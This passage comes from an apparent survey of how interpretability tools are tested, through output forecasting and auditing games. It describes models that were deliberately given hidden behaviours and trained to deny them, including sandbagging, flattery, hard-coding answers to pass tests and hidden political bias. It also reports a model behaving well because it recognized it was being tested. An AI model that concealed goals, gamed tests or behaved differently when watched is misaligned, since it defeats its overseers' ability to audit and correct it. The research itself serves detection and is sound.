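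In one counterfactual item, the classifier had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to predict its label for an edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which it also labelled positive. One of the explanation methods, LIME, estimates how much each word pushes the output up or down. It gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, so a reader could infer that the label would probably stay the same.

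The study tested five methods. LIME raised accuracy on the income classifier by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20), and a method that shows the most similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual items by 9.5 points (1 to 18). No other effect was statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one significant result by chance even if no method worked. But most of the intervals extend about 10 points either side of the estimate, so the other methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

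Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. On film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues made successful prediction their criterion for understanding a model. They tested six methods that produce heatmaps showing which parts of an image most influenced a classifier. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from 723. Each participant saw one kind of heatmap or none, because people who do the task first without explanations and then with them, as in Hase and Bansal's study, might improve through practice alone.

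Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images, and repeated this twice more. They saw no heatmaps during the predictions. If they had, a useless method could have scored perfectly, for example by always putting a bright dot in the left corner for "wolf" and in the right corner for "husky".

| Task | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with the best method | Ratio |
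|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves (biased classifier) | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 1.13 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% | 1.00 |

The ratio, the study's own measure, divides by the baseline instead of subtracting it. This makes tasks hard to compare, because a higher baseline leaves less room for the ratio to grow. On leaves, perfect answers would have given a ratio of only 1.33. With heatmaps, people made about 54% fewer errors on huskies and wolves and 40% fewer on leaves, a smaller difference than the ratios suggest.

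The classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow, which a heatmap shows at a glance. On foxes, where the classifier was wrong about half of the images shown, no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for. A heatmap may highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their width or pointedness matters. They found that methods helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation, but three tasks are thin evidence.

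They also compared their results with a popular automatic measure of faithfulness, the drop in the classifier's score when the highlighted pixels are removed. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people than those that did poorly, and possibly less useful.

### Behaviours found in real conversations

A language model's output is often several paragraphs long and differs between runs, so there is no single output to predict. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether an edit to the prompt would change how often the model shows a particular behaviour. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds the behaviours and runs the edits automatically.

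It starts with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it. An agent running on the same model then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. It collects 30 new responses for each edit, and a second model answers the same question about every response. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 go further.

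One investigation concerned Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, which had to explain an animation script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake, treating "max" as the upper limit, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30, a drop of 83 percentage points.

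Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between. Each investigation supplies at most two true and two false claims. Applying these thresholds to some of the edits in the example gives the following labels:

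| Edit to the prompt | Wrong range | Shift (points) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | True |
| Rename them to "range" and "offset" | 20% | 67 | True |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% | 43 | Discarded |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | Discarded |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 | False |

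The wide gap between the thresholds guards against noise. If a behaviour occurs half the time, its rate in two batches of 30 responses will typically differ by about 13 points by chance. A 50-point shift is nearly four times as large.

The agent's explanation was that names suggesting a range override Gemma's own arithmetic. This is plausible, but the example shows why Karvonen and colleagues don't treat such explanations as ground truth. The request to find bugs halved the error rate, yet the agent's report lists this edit as evidence against the rival explanation that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to be helpful. The labels don't depend on such judgements, because they come only from the measured rates.

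The researchers built the final test set by balancing true and false claims and using language models to remove claims with a vague cause, an effect that didn't repeat, or several changes at once. This reduced the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

### Three tools that read activations

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had no other information. In the other conditions it could make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in free text. The third, a sparse autoencoder, returned the 15 most active features at each chosen position, with a description of each.

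The score, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers repeated the test with predictors from two other companies.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
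| + sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same when the researchers varied the number of calls and positions, put back the claims they had filtered out, and tried a second target model. When they let the target model reason before answering, the tools didn't help even on claims where the baseline predictor was unsure.

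The sparse autoencoder result is the most directly relevant to activation prediction, because activation-prediction tests score explanations like these feature descriptions. The descriptions did not help here, but the study didn't compare features with high-scoring descriptions to features with low-scoring ones, so better descriptions might still have helped.

The tools' outputs almost always described both the factor the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. For 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, a judge model searched the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for any that explicitly gave the edited factor as the cause. It found one for only three claims (0.6%). Checking every position in the conversation, rather than only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

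Weaker clues were more common. At least one output supported the proposed cause for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the predictor's own estimate raised AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly duplicated information the predictor already had from the conversation.

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so it did slightly worse overall.

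In earlier runs, the autoencoder's outputs helped the predictor in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The autoencoder's outputs kept repeating that idea without mentioning decompilers, which suggested a memorized association. The predictor correctly changed its prediction to say that the mistake would persist without the surrounding code. In the second, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's outputs were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

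Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their result. All three tools read activations, so methods based on weights or circuits might do better. The predictors couldn't edit the prompt or change activations, since that would amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. The test covers only behaviours whose causes a clean edit can reveal.

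The tools had done well in earlier auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide something and an auditor tries to find it. There, the hidden behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the predictor can usually already see the cause of the model's behaviour, and the hard part is working out which of many visible things matters.

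### A rule that the model may reveal when asked

Even when an interpretability tool seems to help, the auditor may not have needed it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that an auditor may be able to recover a hidden rule just by prompting the model. A study that doesn't control for this may credit the tool with information the auditor could have got from prompting alone.

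To control for it, they trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each input had ten named fields, such as brand or horsepower, and each copy learned a random decision tree that used one to four of them. A third of the copies learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields, and the rest had no training in explaining their decisions.

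A predictor saw a copy's decisions on ten random inputs and had to predict its decisions on the other 90. In one condition, it also saw how the copy continued its own answer after the words "yes, because" or "no, because". In others, it saw the output of one interpretability tool. One language model worked out a rule from this information and another applied it, with the same instructions in every condition.

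| Predictor's information | No training in explaining | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| + the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| + gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| + relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| + sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| + circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
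| Ten decisions, program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the copies gave true explanations, asking them worked better than any tool. Otherwise, the best methods were gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each field would affect the output, and relevance patching, a related way of scoring each field's contribution. The other tools did not reliably help.

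Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (a unit like the bit), that the tool's output gives about the model's answer on a new input, beyond what the predictor already knows from that input, the ten decisions and any explanation. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the tool adds no information, the gain is zero.

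Real predictors aren't the best possible, though, and the last row of the table suggests that this matters. In the false-explanation condition, a simple program that saw only the ten decisions, but knew that the rule was a decision tree, scored 78.5%, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching. So a predictor that made better use of the ten decisions could have achieved nearly all of relevance patching's uplift in that condition without looking inside the model. A weak baseline makes a tool look more useful.

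Relevance patching did improve on the program at identifying relevant fields. In the condition without training in explaining, the predictor's F1 score was 78% with relevance patching, compared with 68% for the program and 62% for the language models without a tool. A further analysis suggests this is because relevance patching was more sensitive to whether a field was part of the rule, which accounted for 56% of the variation in its scores. For the logit lens, which shows the words an intermediate layer makes most likely, it accounted for only 2%, while the identity of the field accounted for 47%. Most tools detected that the model was processing information about a field, but not whether the decision depended on it.

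These were small models with planted rules and clearly named fields, so the exact figures may not carry over to the conversations in CHIVE. But *Pando* suggests a gap in the CHIVE study, which didn't test gradient methods. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change to the input, which is closer than an activation to what the predictor has to work out.

### Predictors that can bypass the explanation

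Most of these recent tests use a language model as the predictor. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that such a predictor can often do well by solving the task itself. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Like Hase and Bansal, they used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5.

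Some predictors were given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Matching every correct output would contribute only 0.5. The other 0.2 must come from the incorrect half, so these predictors matched at least 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the same texts are hard for both models. Balancing the items therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor without information about the classifier will score 0.5.

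Three kinds of explanation usually improved the predictions only a little. In one test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with terms like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed terms like "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

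Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" doesn't reliably hide them, because an explanation can reveal which class is which. Poché and colleagues deliberately made an explanation that associates Class_0 with the concept "surgeon" but contains no information about how the classifier tells surgeons from dentists. The predictor can then recognize surgeons by itself and answer "Class_0". This explanation scored higher than every real concept-based method they tested.

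Uplift corrects for the first of these problems but not the second. A predictor that can solve the task without the explanation does so in both conditions, so subtracting the baseline removes that success. But when the explanation reveals the class names, they help the predictor only when it has the explanation, so their effect counts as uplift.

The study doesn't show that language models always ignore explanations. Explanations made more difference on a harder task, sorting texts by emotions such as anger and annoyance, and one predictor behaved differently from the rest. All the predictors were fairly small, with up to about 15 billion weights, and didn't reason before answering. The larger predictors in CHIVE did change their answers in response to the tools, but the answers didn't improve.

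An explanation can also improve predictions for reasons that have little to do with the model it explains. Hong and Roth had a language model predict how three other models would answer questions about short passages. When the predictor was given Llama-3's step-by-step reasoning about one question, its accuracy at predicting Llama-3's answer to another question about the same passage rose by 24.0 points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy at predicting the other two models by 18.2 points on average, so most of the improvement apparently came from information about the passage or the task. Each model's own reasoning still helped more in predicting its answers than another model's reasoning did, so some of the improvement was specific to the model.

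A better control would therefore compare the model's own explanation with another model's, as well as with no explanation. If a predictor learns as much about Llama-3 from Mistral's explanation as from Llama-3's own, Llama-3's explanation may be helpful, but it isn't evidence of any special knowledge of Llama-3.

Other results are more favourable to models' explanations of themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations help predict behaviour in seven domains, compared with a baseline without them, and reports that models have some advantage in explaining themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models as predictors, which is a useful check on whether an explanation helps both. In CHIVE, however, the models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions. After the models were trained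 on the pipeline's explanations, their own explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues think the tasks may explain the difference from the positive results, since explaining a classification of structured data is different from explaining odd behaviour in a conversation.

### Closer to use, further from the mechanism

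Forecasting a model's outputs is closer to what most users need than predicting its activations. A developer who wants to stop Gemma from misreading randomNum can use the fact that renaming two parameters almost eliminates the error, but might get no help from a perfect description of one neuron. Describing a unit that has no effect on the answer also earns no credit on an output test, unless the description helps in some other way.

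But a forecast can succeed without any knowledge of the mechanism. The explanation about parameter names describes how Gemma's outputs depend on its inputs, and Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim of this kind. The parameter-name explanation would be true whether Gemma's preference for the usual meaning of "max" came from one unit or ten thousand.

A training experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about its own behaviour, and trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same claims. The two did equally well on new claims about Qwen, and the result was the same when the roles were swapped. Both models learned to forecast from records of past behaviour, and sharing the target model's weights gave no detectable advantage. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used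 the pipeline to generate training data from another Qwen model, so good forecasters of this kind may become common. Their success would be weak evidence that anyone understands the models' internals.

An activation-prediction test at least has a target inside the network. To do well on a version with the shortcuts removed, a description has to contain something true about what activates the unit. If it does badly, researchers know which description to revise or which unit to study further. A failed forecast of the model's behaviour is harder to diagnose, because the tool may have read the wrong activations, its output may have been wrong, or the predictor may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct output.

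A correct explanation can produce zero uplift. People can already guess that deleting "not" from a review may change its label, so a correct explanation of that effect wouldn't improve their predictions. Focusing on cases where the baseline predictor is wrong or unsure makes uplift easier to detect, but the result then applies only to those cases. Poché and colleagues partly take this approach when they recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes.

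Some defenders of interpretability tools say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This suggests that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the easy part, though four cases is a small sample.

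Anyone who can run a model can make an edit and observe its effect, so they don't need to forecast it. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and treat their test as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognized that it was being tested. They consider failure on the proxy a bad sign for these harder questions. That seems right for whether the recognition caused the good behaviour, since the tools so rarely connected causes with effects. It is a weaker argument against using the tools to find out whether the model had recognized the test at all, because that requires detecting a concept, not tracing its effects. Activation prediction is closer to a test of the ability to detect concepts.

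## Finding faults in a model as a test

A developer may worry that a language model secretly favours one country's interests, or that an image classifier makes a particular mistake whenever there is a fork in the picture. Good explanations of the network should help her find out. To test whether they do, researchers plant a fault in a network so that they know the right answer, give an auditor the explanations, and measure how often the auditor finds the fault. As in forecasting, the important measure is how much better the auditor does with the explanations than without them.

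The test resembles Lazebnik's radio repair, except that auditors usually only have to work out what is wrong.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50. Each was a trojan, a learned link between a trigger in the image and a specific wrong answer. For one of them, they pasted a smiley emoji into one training photograph in 3,000 and relabeled those photographs "bullfrog". After further training on the altered data, the network answered "bullfrog" for 96% of new photographs containing the emoji. Other triggers were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, or ordinary objects. A fork made the network answer "cicada" about 31% of the time.

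The researchers compared nine methods of producing images that reveal a trigger, including several forms of feature visualization. Participants saw the images for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The 1,000 participants were split into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine.

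None of the nine methods got people above 50%. If people guess when they don't know the answer, a score of 50% means they know it on about 43% of questions, since (0.50 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.43. No method worked for the visual styles. The group that saw all the images did best, though not by a significant margin.

One form of feature visualization was among the best methods when it showed the output unit for the wrong answer, but it worked less well when it showed units from the layer before. To choose those units, Casper and colleagues doubled each unit's activation in turn and kept the ten that most increased the score for the wrong answer. The ten units therefore affected the output, but pictures of what activates them were little help in finding the trigger. Casper and colleagues think that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that many of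 the units shown had little to do with the trigger. The selection may have made this worse because it used ordinary photographs, and the units that most increase the score for "cicada" on those photographs presumably detect cicadas, not forks.

Real faults would be harder to find than planted trojans. Every method started from the wrong answer the trojan produces, but a developer wouldn't know which of the network's 1,000 classes to investigate. Casper and colleagues also warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association. They set up a competition on the same benchmark and called for similar work on language models. Auditing games have since provided it.

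### Faults that users have not been warned about

Someone choosing from eight triggers already knows that the model has one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had earlier asked whether explanations help people who have had no such warning. They trained classifiers on images with a spurious signal, which goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. One such signal was a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

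In the human part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
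|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works without a warning, because none led people to reject the faulty model. The explanations may have helped slightly, since without a warning the faulty model's median rating was 4 when people saw no explanation and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating might well go into use.

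A warning about the fault matters because TCAV can only test concepts that the user has thought to supply, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag in an image without one. When the tag was there, heatmaps often highlighted it even for models that didn't rely on it, so they can also raise false alarms. Heatmaps did help people with the huskies and wolves, but that case was easier because the suspicious background was in the photographs they studied.

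*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general conclusion. It proposed a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argued that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. Later research on language models kept the most important part of Adebayo's design, an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a language model and usually trains the model to deny having one. A second team has to identify the fault. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

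Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to please the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' tools included SAEs, and many people took the result as a success for interpretability. The Google DeepMind interpretability team admires the game but has pointed out that the auditors could search a dataset containing some of the documents that had planted the objective, so a clever text search might have been enough. With only four teams, nobody can estimate how much any one tool contributed.

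Auditors can't repeat the same game once they have learned the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used one team of auditors and ten models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. SAEs and some other methods looked promising only afterwards, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming. The researchers rightly call this weak evidence that the methods would have worked in the game, since it is much easier to find a pattern that separates two groups when you already know the groups.

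In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made the game repeatable by using small language models as auditors. They trained models to use a secret without revealing it. The secret was a particular word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender. The auditor received the output of one method and had to guess the secret.

Some of the methods were black-box, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In prefilling, for instance, the auditor's side writes the start of the model's own answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Others were white-box, meaning that they look inside. One of these used an SAE to list features that are active while the model handles a question about its secret. Since many features are active on almost any text, the researchers ranked them by

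score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is how often the feature is active in general. As an invented example, a feature for questions might have an average activation of 5 but be active 10% of the time, which gives 5 × 2.3 = 11.5. A feature for gold with an average activation of only 2 that is active 0.01% of the time would score 2 × 9.2 = 18.4, and so rank higher.

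The white-box methods consistently helped the auditor, but less than the best black-box methods did, and prefilling helped most. The test was fairly easy because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. When the secret was the user's gender, the auditor only had to choose between two options.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* is a much larger test, in which the auditor has to discover what kind of fault it is looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or hard-coding answers to pass programming tests and presenting them as real solutions. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, half with a milder method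 and half with a stricter one that also penalized confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training give 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten possible behaviours, and a language model checked whether any of them was right. An agent could guess correctly by luck if it listed common faults such as flattery, but the agent without extra tools had the same chance. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

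| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a second model wrote many different prompts for the auditor, and without these prompts the tools did no better than chat alone. The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. On models trained with documents and the milder secrecy training, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with conversations instead of documents, they made almost no difference. On models with the stricter secrecy training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage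 points.

Across all four kinds of model, the average uplift from white-box tools is roughly zero, but it rises to about 3 points if honesty steering is excluded and only the other four tools are counted. Activation oracles and the better kind of steering each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but a useless tool would do at least that well about 40% of the time by chance.

Black-box tools may have outperformed other tools partly because of how the researchers planted the faults. Text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside any conversation, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, presumably because it drew out similar documents. Some models had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the auditor had such a model write the user's next message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.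 On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter secrecy training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder secrecy training. This may partly explain why white-box tools helped only on models with that training, though the researchers developed the black-box tools on the same 12 models.

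A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. For the model that hard-codes answers, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating those faults. The SAE was more helpful for finding a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

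Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It makes a poor result as hard to interpret as a failed forecast, because a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on examples that all concern the same thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this can leave a trace throughout the model. They ran the original and altered versions of a model on 10,000 ordinary texts and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

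average difference = mean of (altered activation − original activation)

This difference contained information about the planted subject even though the texts had nothing to do with it. When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke became one about cat coffee. An agent with access to such results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model.

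The researchers suspect that the altered models overfit to what their training examples have in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well. Cywiński and colleagues had added ten times as much unrelated conversation to two of their three training sets for this reason. An auditor looking for a natural fault may find no such trace, and may have no fault-free version of the model to compare it with.

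Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. One method, meant to be more realistic, altered part of the data for a late stage of the model's original training instead of adding the quirk to a finished model. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on some models only because the quirk was more obvious.

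How easily white-box tools could find a quirk still varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the more realistic method was used, and usually much harder still when the model had learned them by imitating another model. SAEs gave so little useful information that the researchers left them out of the main results. But these models had only about a billion weights, and no training method consistently made detection easiest across all quirks and tools. The study gives stronger evidence that scores on planted faults depend on the training method than that any particular method is realistic.

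Researchers don't yet agree on how to make planted faults more natural. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data, which Cywiński and colleagues had done to make their models more realistic. It finds that several proposed signs of realism correlate with how easy a medical model's fault is to audit, but it doesn't establish causation. Until someone can compare planted faults with a good collection of natural ones, Sheshadri and colleagues' advice to test tools on many kinds of altered model seems sensible. Karvonen and colleagues' null result on natural behaviours is another reason for caution.

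### Judging interpretability by its results

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now grounds its work in proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on today's models and which stand in for goals they can't yet test, such as detecting a future model that hides its intentions. Success on a proxy task should give them reason to believe they are closer to the goal it stands in for.

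The argument draws on the team's experience with SAEs. In 2024 the team spent months making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but this taught it little about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Activation-prediction scores arguably have the same limitation. If an average simulation score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, nobody can tell from that alone what new things researchers can do.

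The team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in certain tests. The model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with a fairly simple intervention and a very incomplete understanding of the model. Suppressing the representation may itself have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, though the team doubts this. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including black-box ones, which fits the results of *AuditBench*.

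Under Goodhart's law, a proxy can stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it. The team acknowledges this and gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models which write that they are about to lie. Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every model that lies without saying so. Similarly, researchers who keep improving a tool on planted faults may end up with one that detects narrow training rather than the faults themselves. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could stop tracking the goal. This is good advice, but it doesn't include a way to recognize when that has happened, especially if the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

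In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that calls for pragmatic work will leave it unclear what works unless researchers formalize what they mean by a concrete task. For an audit, this might mean stating which decision depends on the result and how bad each kind of mistake would be, which a single success rate can't reflect. Missing a fault in a model that controls a power grid is much worse than a week's delay, but for a recipe app the delay may be worse.

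Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which shows an engineer what her code is doing at each step. Without one, she has to run many small experiments that each give her little information and may mislead her. Gao also expects future systems to be very different from current ones. If people know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

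Gao still favours measurement, including a demanding test that replaces real activations with simulated ones. OpenAI mostly set this test aside in 2023 because it was expensive. Gao says that every method currently scores zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of, which leaves plenty of room for progress.

A commenter on Gao's essay replied that no one could hold every detail of a large model in their head, and that anything less than full understanding begins to look like the pragmatic approach. A more general argument for basic research is that its benefits are hard to foresee. Newton could not have listed the uses of mechanics in advance, and he might have stopped early if he had been required to show results on a chosen task within weeks. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. *Scalable End-to-End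 Interpretability* takes a middle position, arguing that each side has noticed something important and missed something else.

Both sides could be right about their own goals. A company that has to decide next month whether to release a model needs whatever finds the most faults. But the most successful tools in *AuditBench* don't use the model's internals, so finding faults can't be the same as understanding how a network works. An auditor can use prefilling to find out what a model was trained to do without learning anything about how it does it.

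### Comparison with activation prediction

Planted-fault tests cost more than activation-prediction tests and give fewer independent results.

| | Activation prediction | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2 for each pair of a unit and an explanation, in the cheapest crowdsourced study | At least one altered model, then repeated audits for each tool |
| Right answer | The unit's measured activation | The planted fault, with a judge to decide whether a report matches it |
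| Network | Usually unaltered | Altered for the test |
| Question | Rarely one that a user would ask | Close to what a developer wants to know |

In *AuditBench*, the agent wrote about 22 million tokens for each tool, not counting the tools' own output, but the results cover only 14 behaviours. More attempts on the same models can't show how well a tool would do on other behaviours. Experimenters who measure activations can add thousands of new units or inputs with little extra work.

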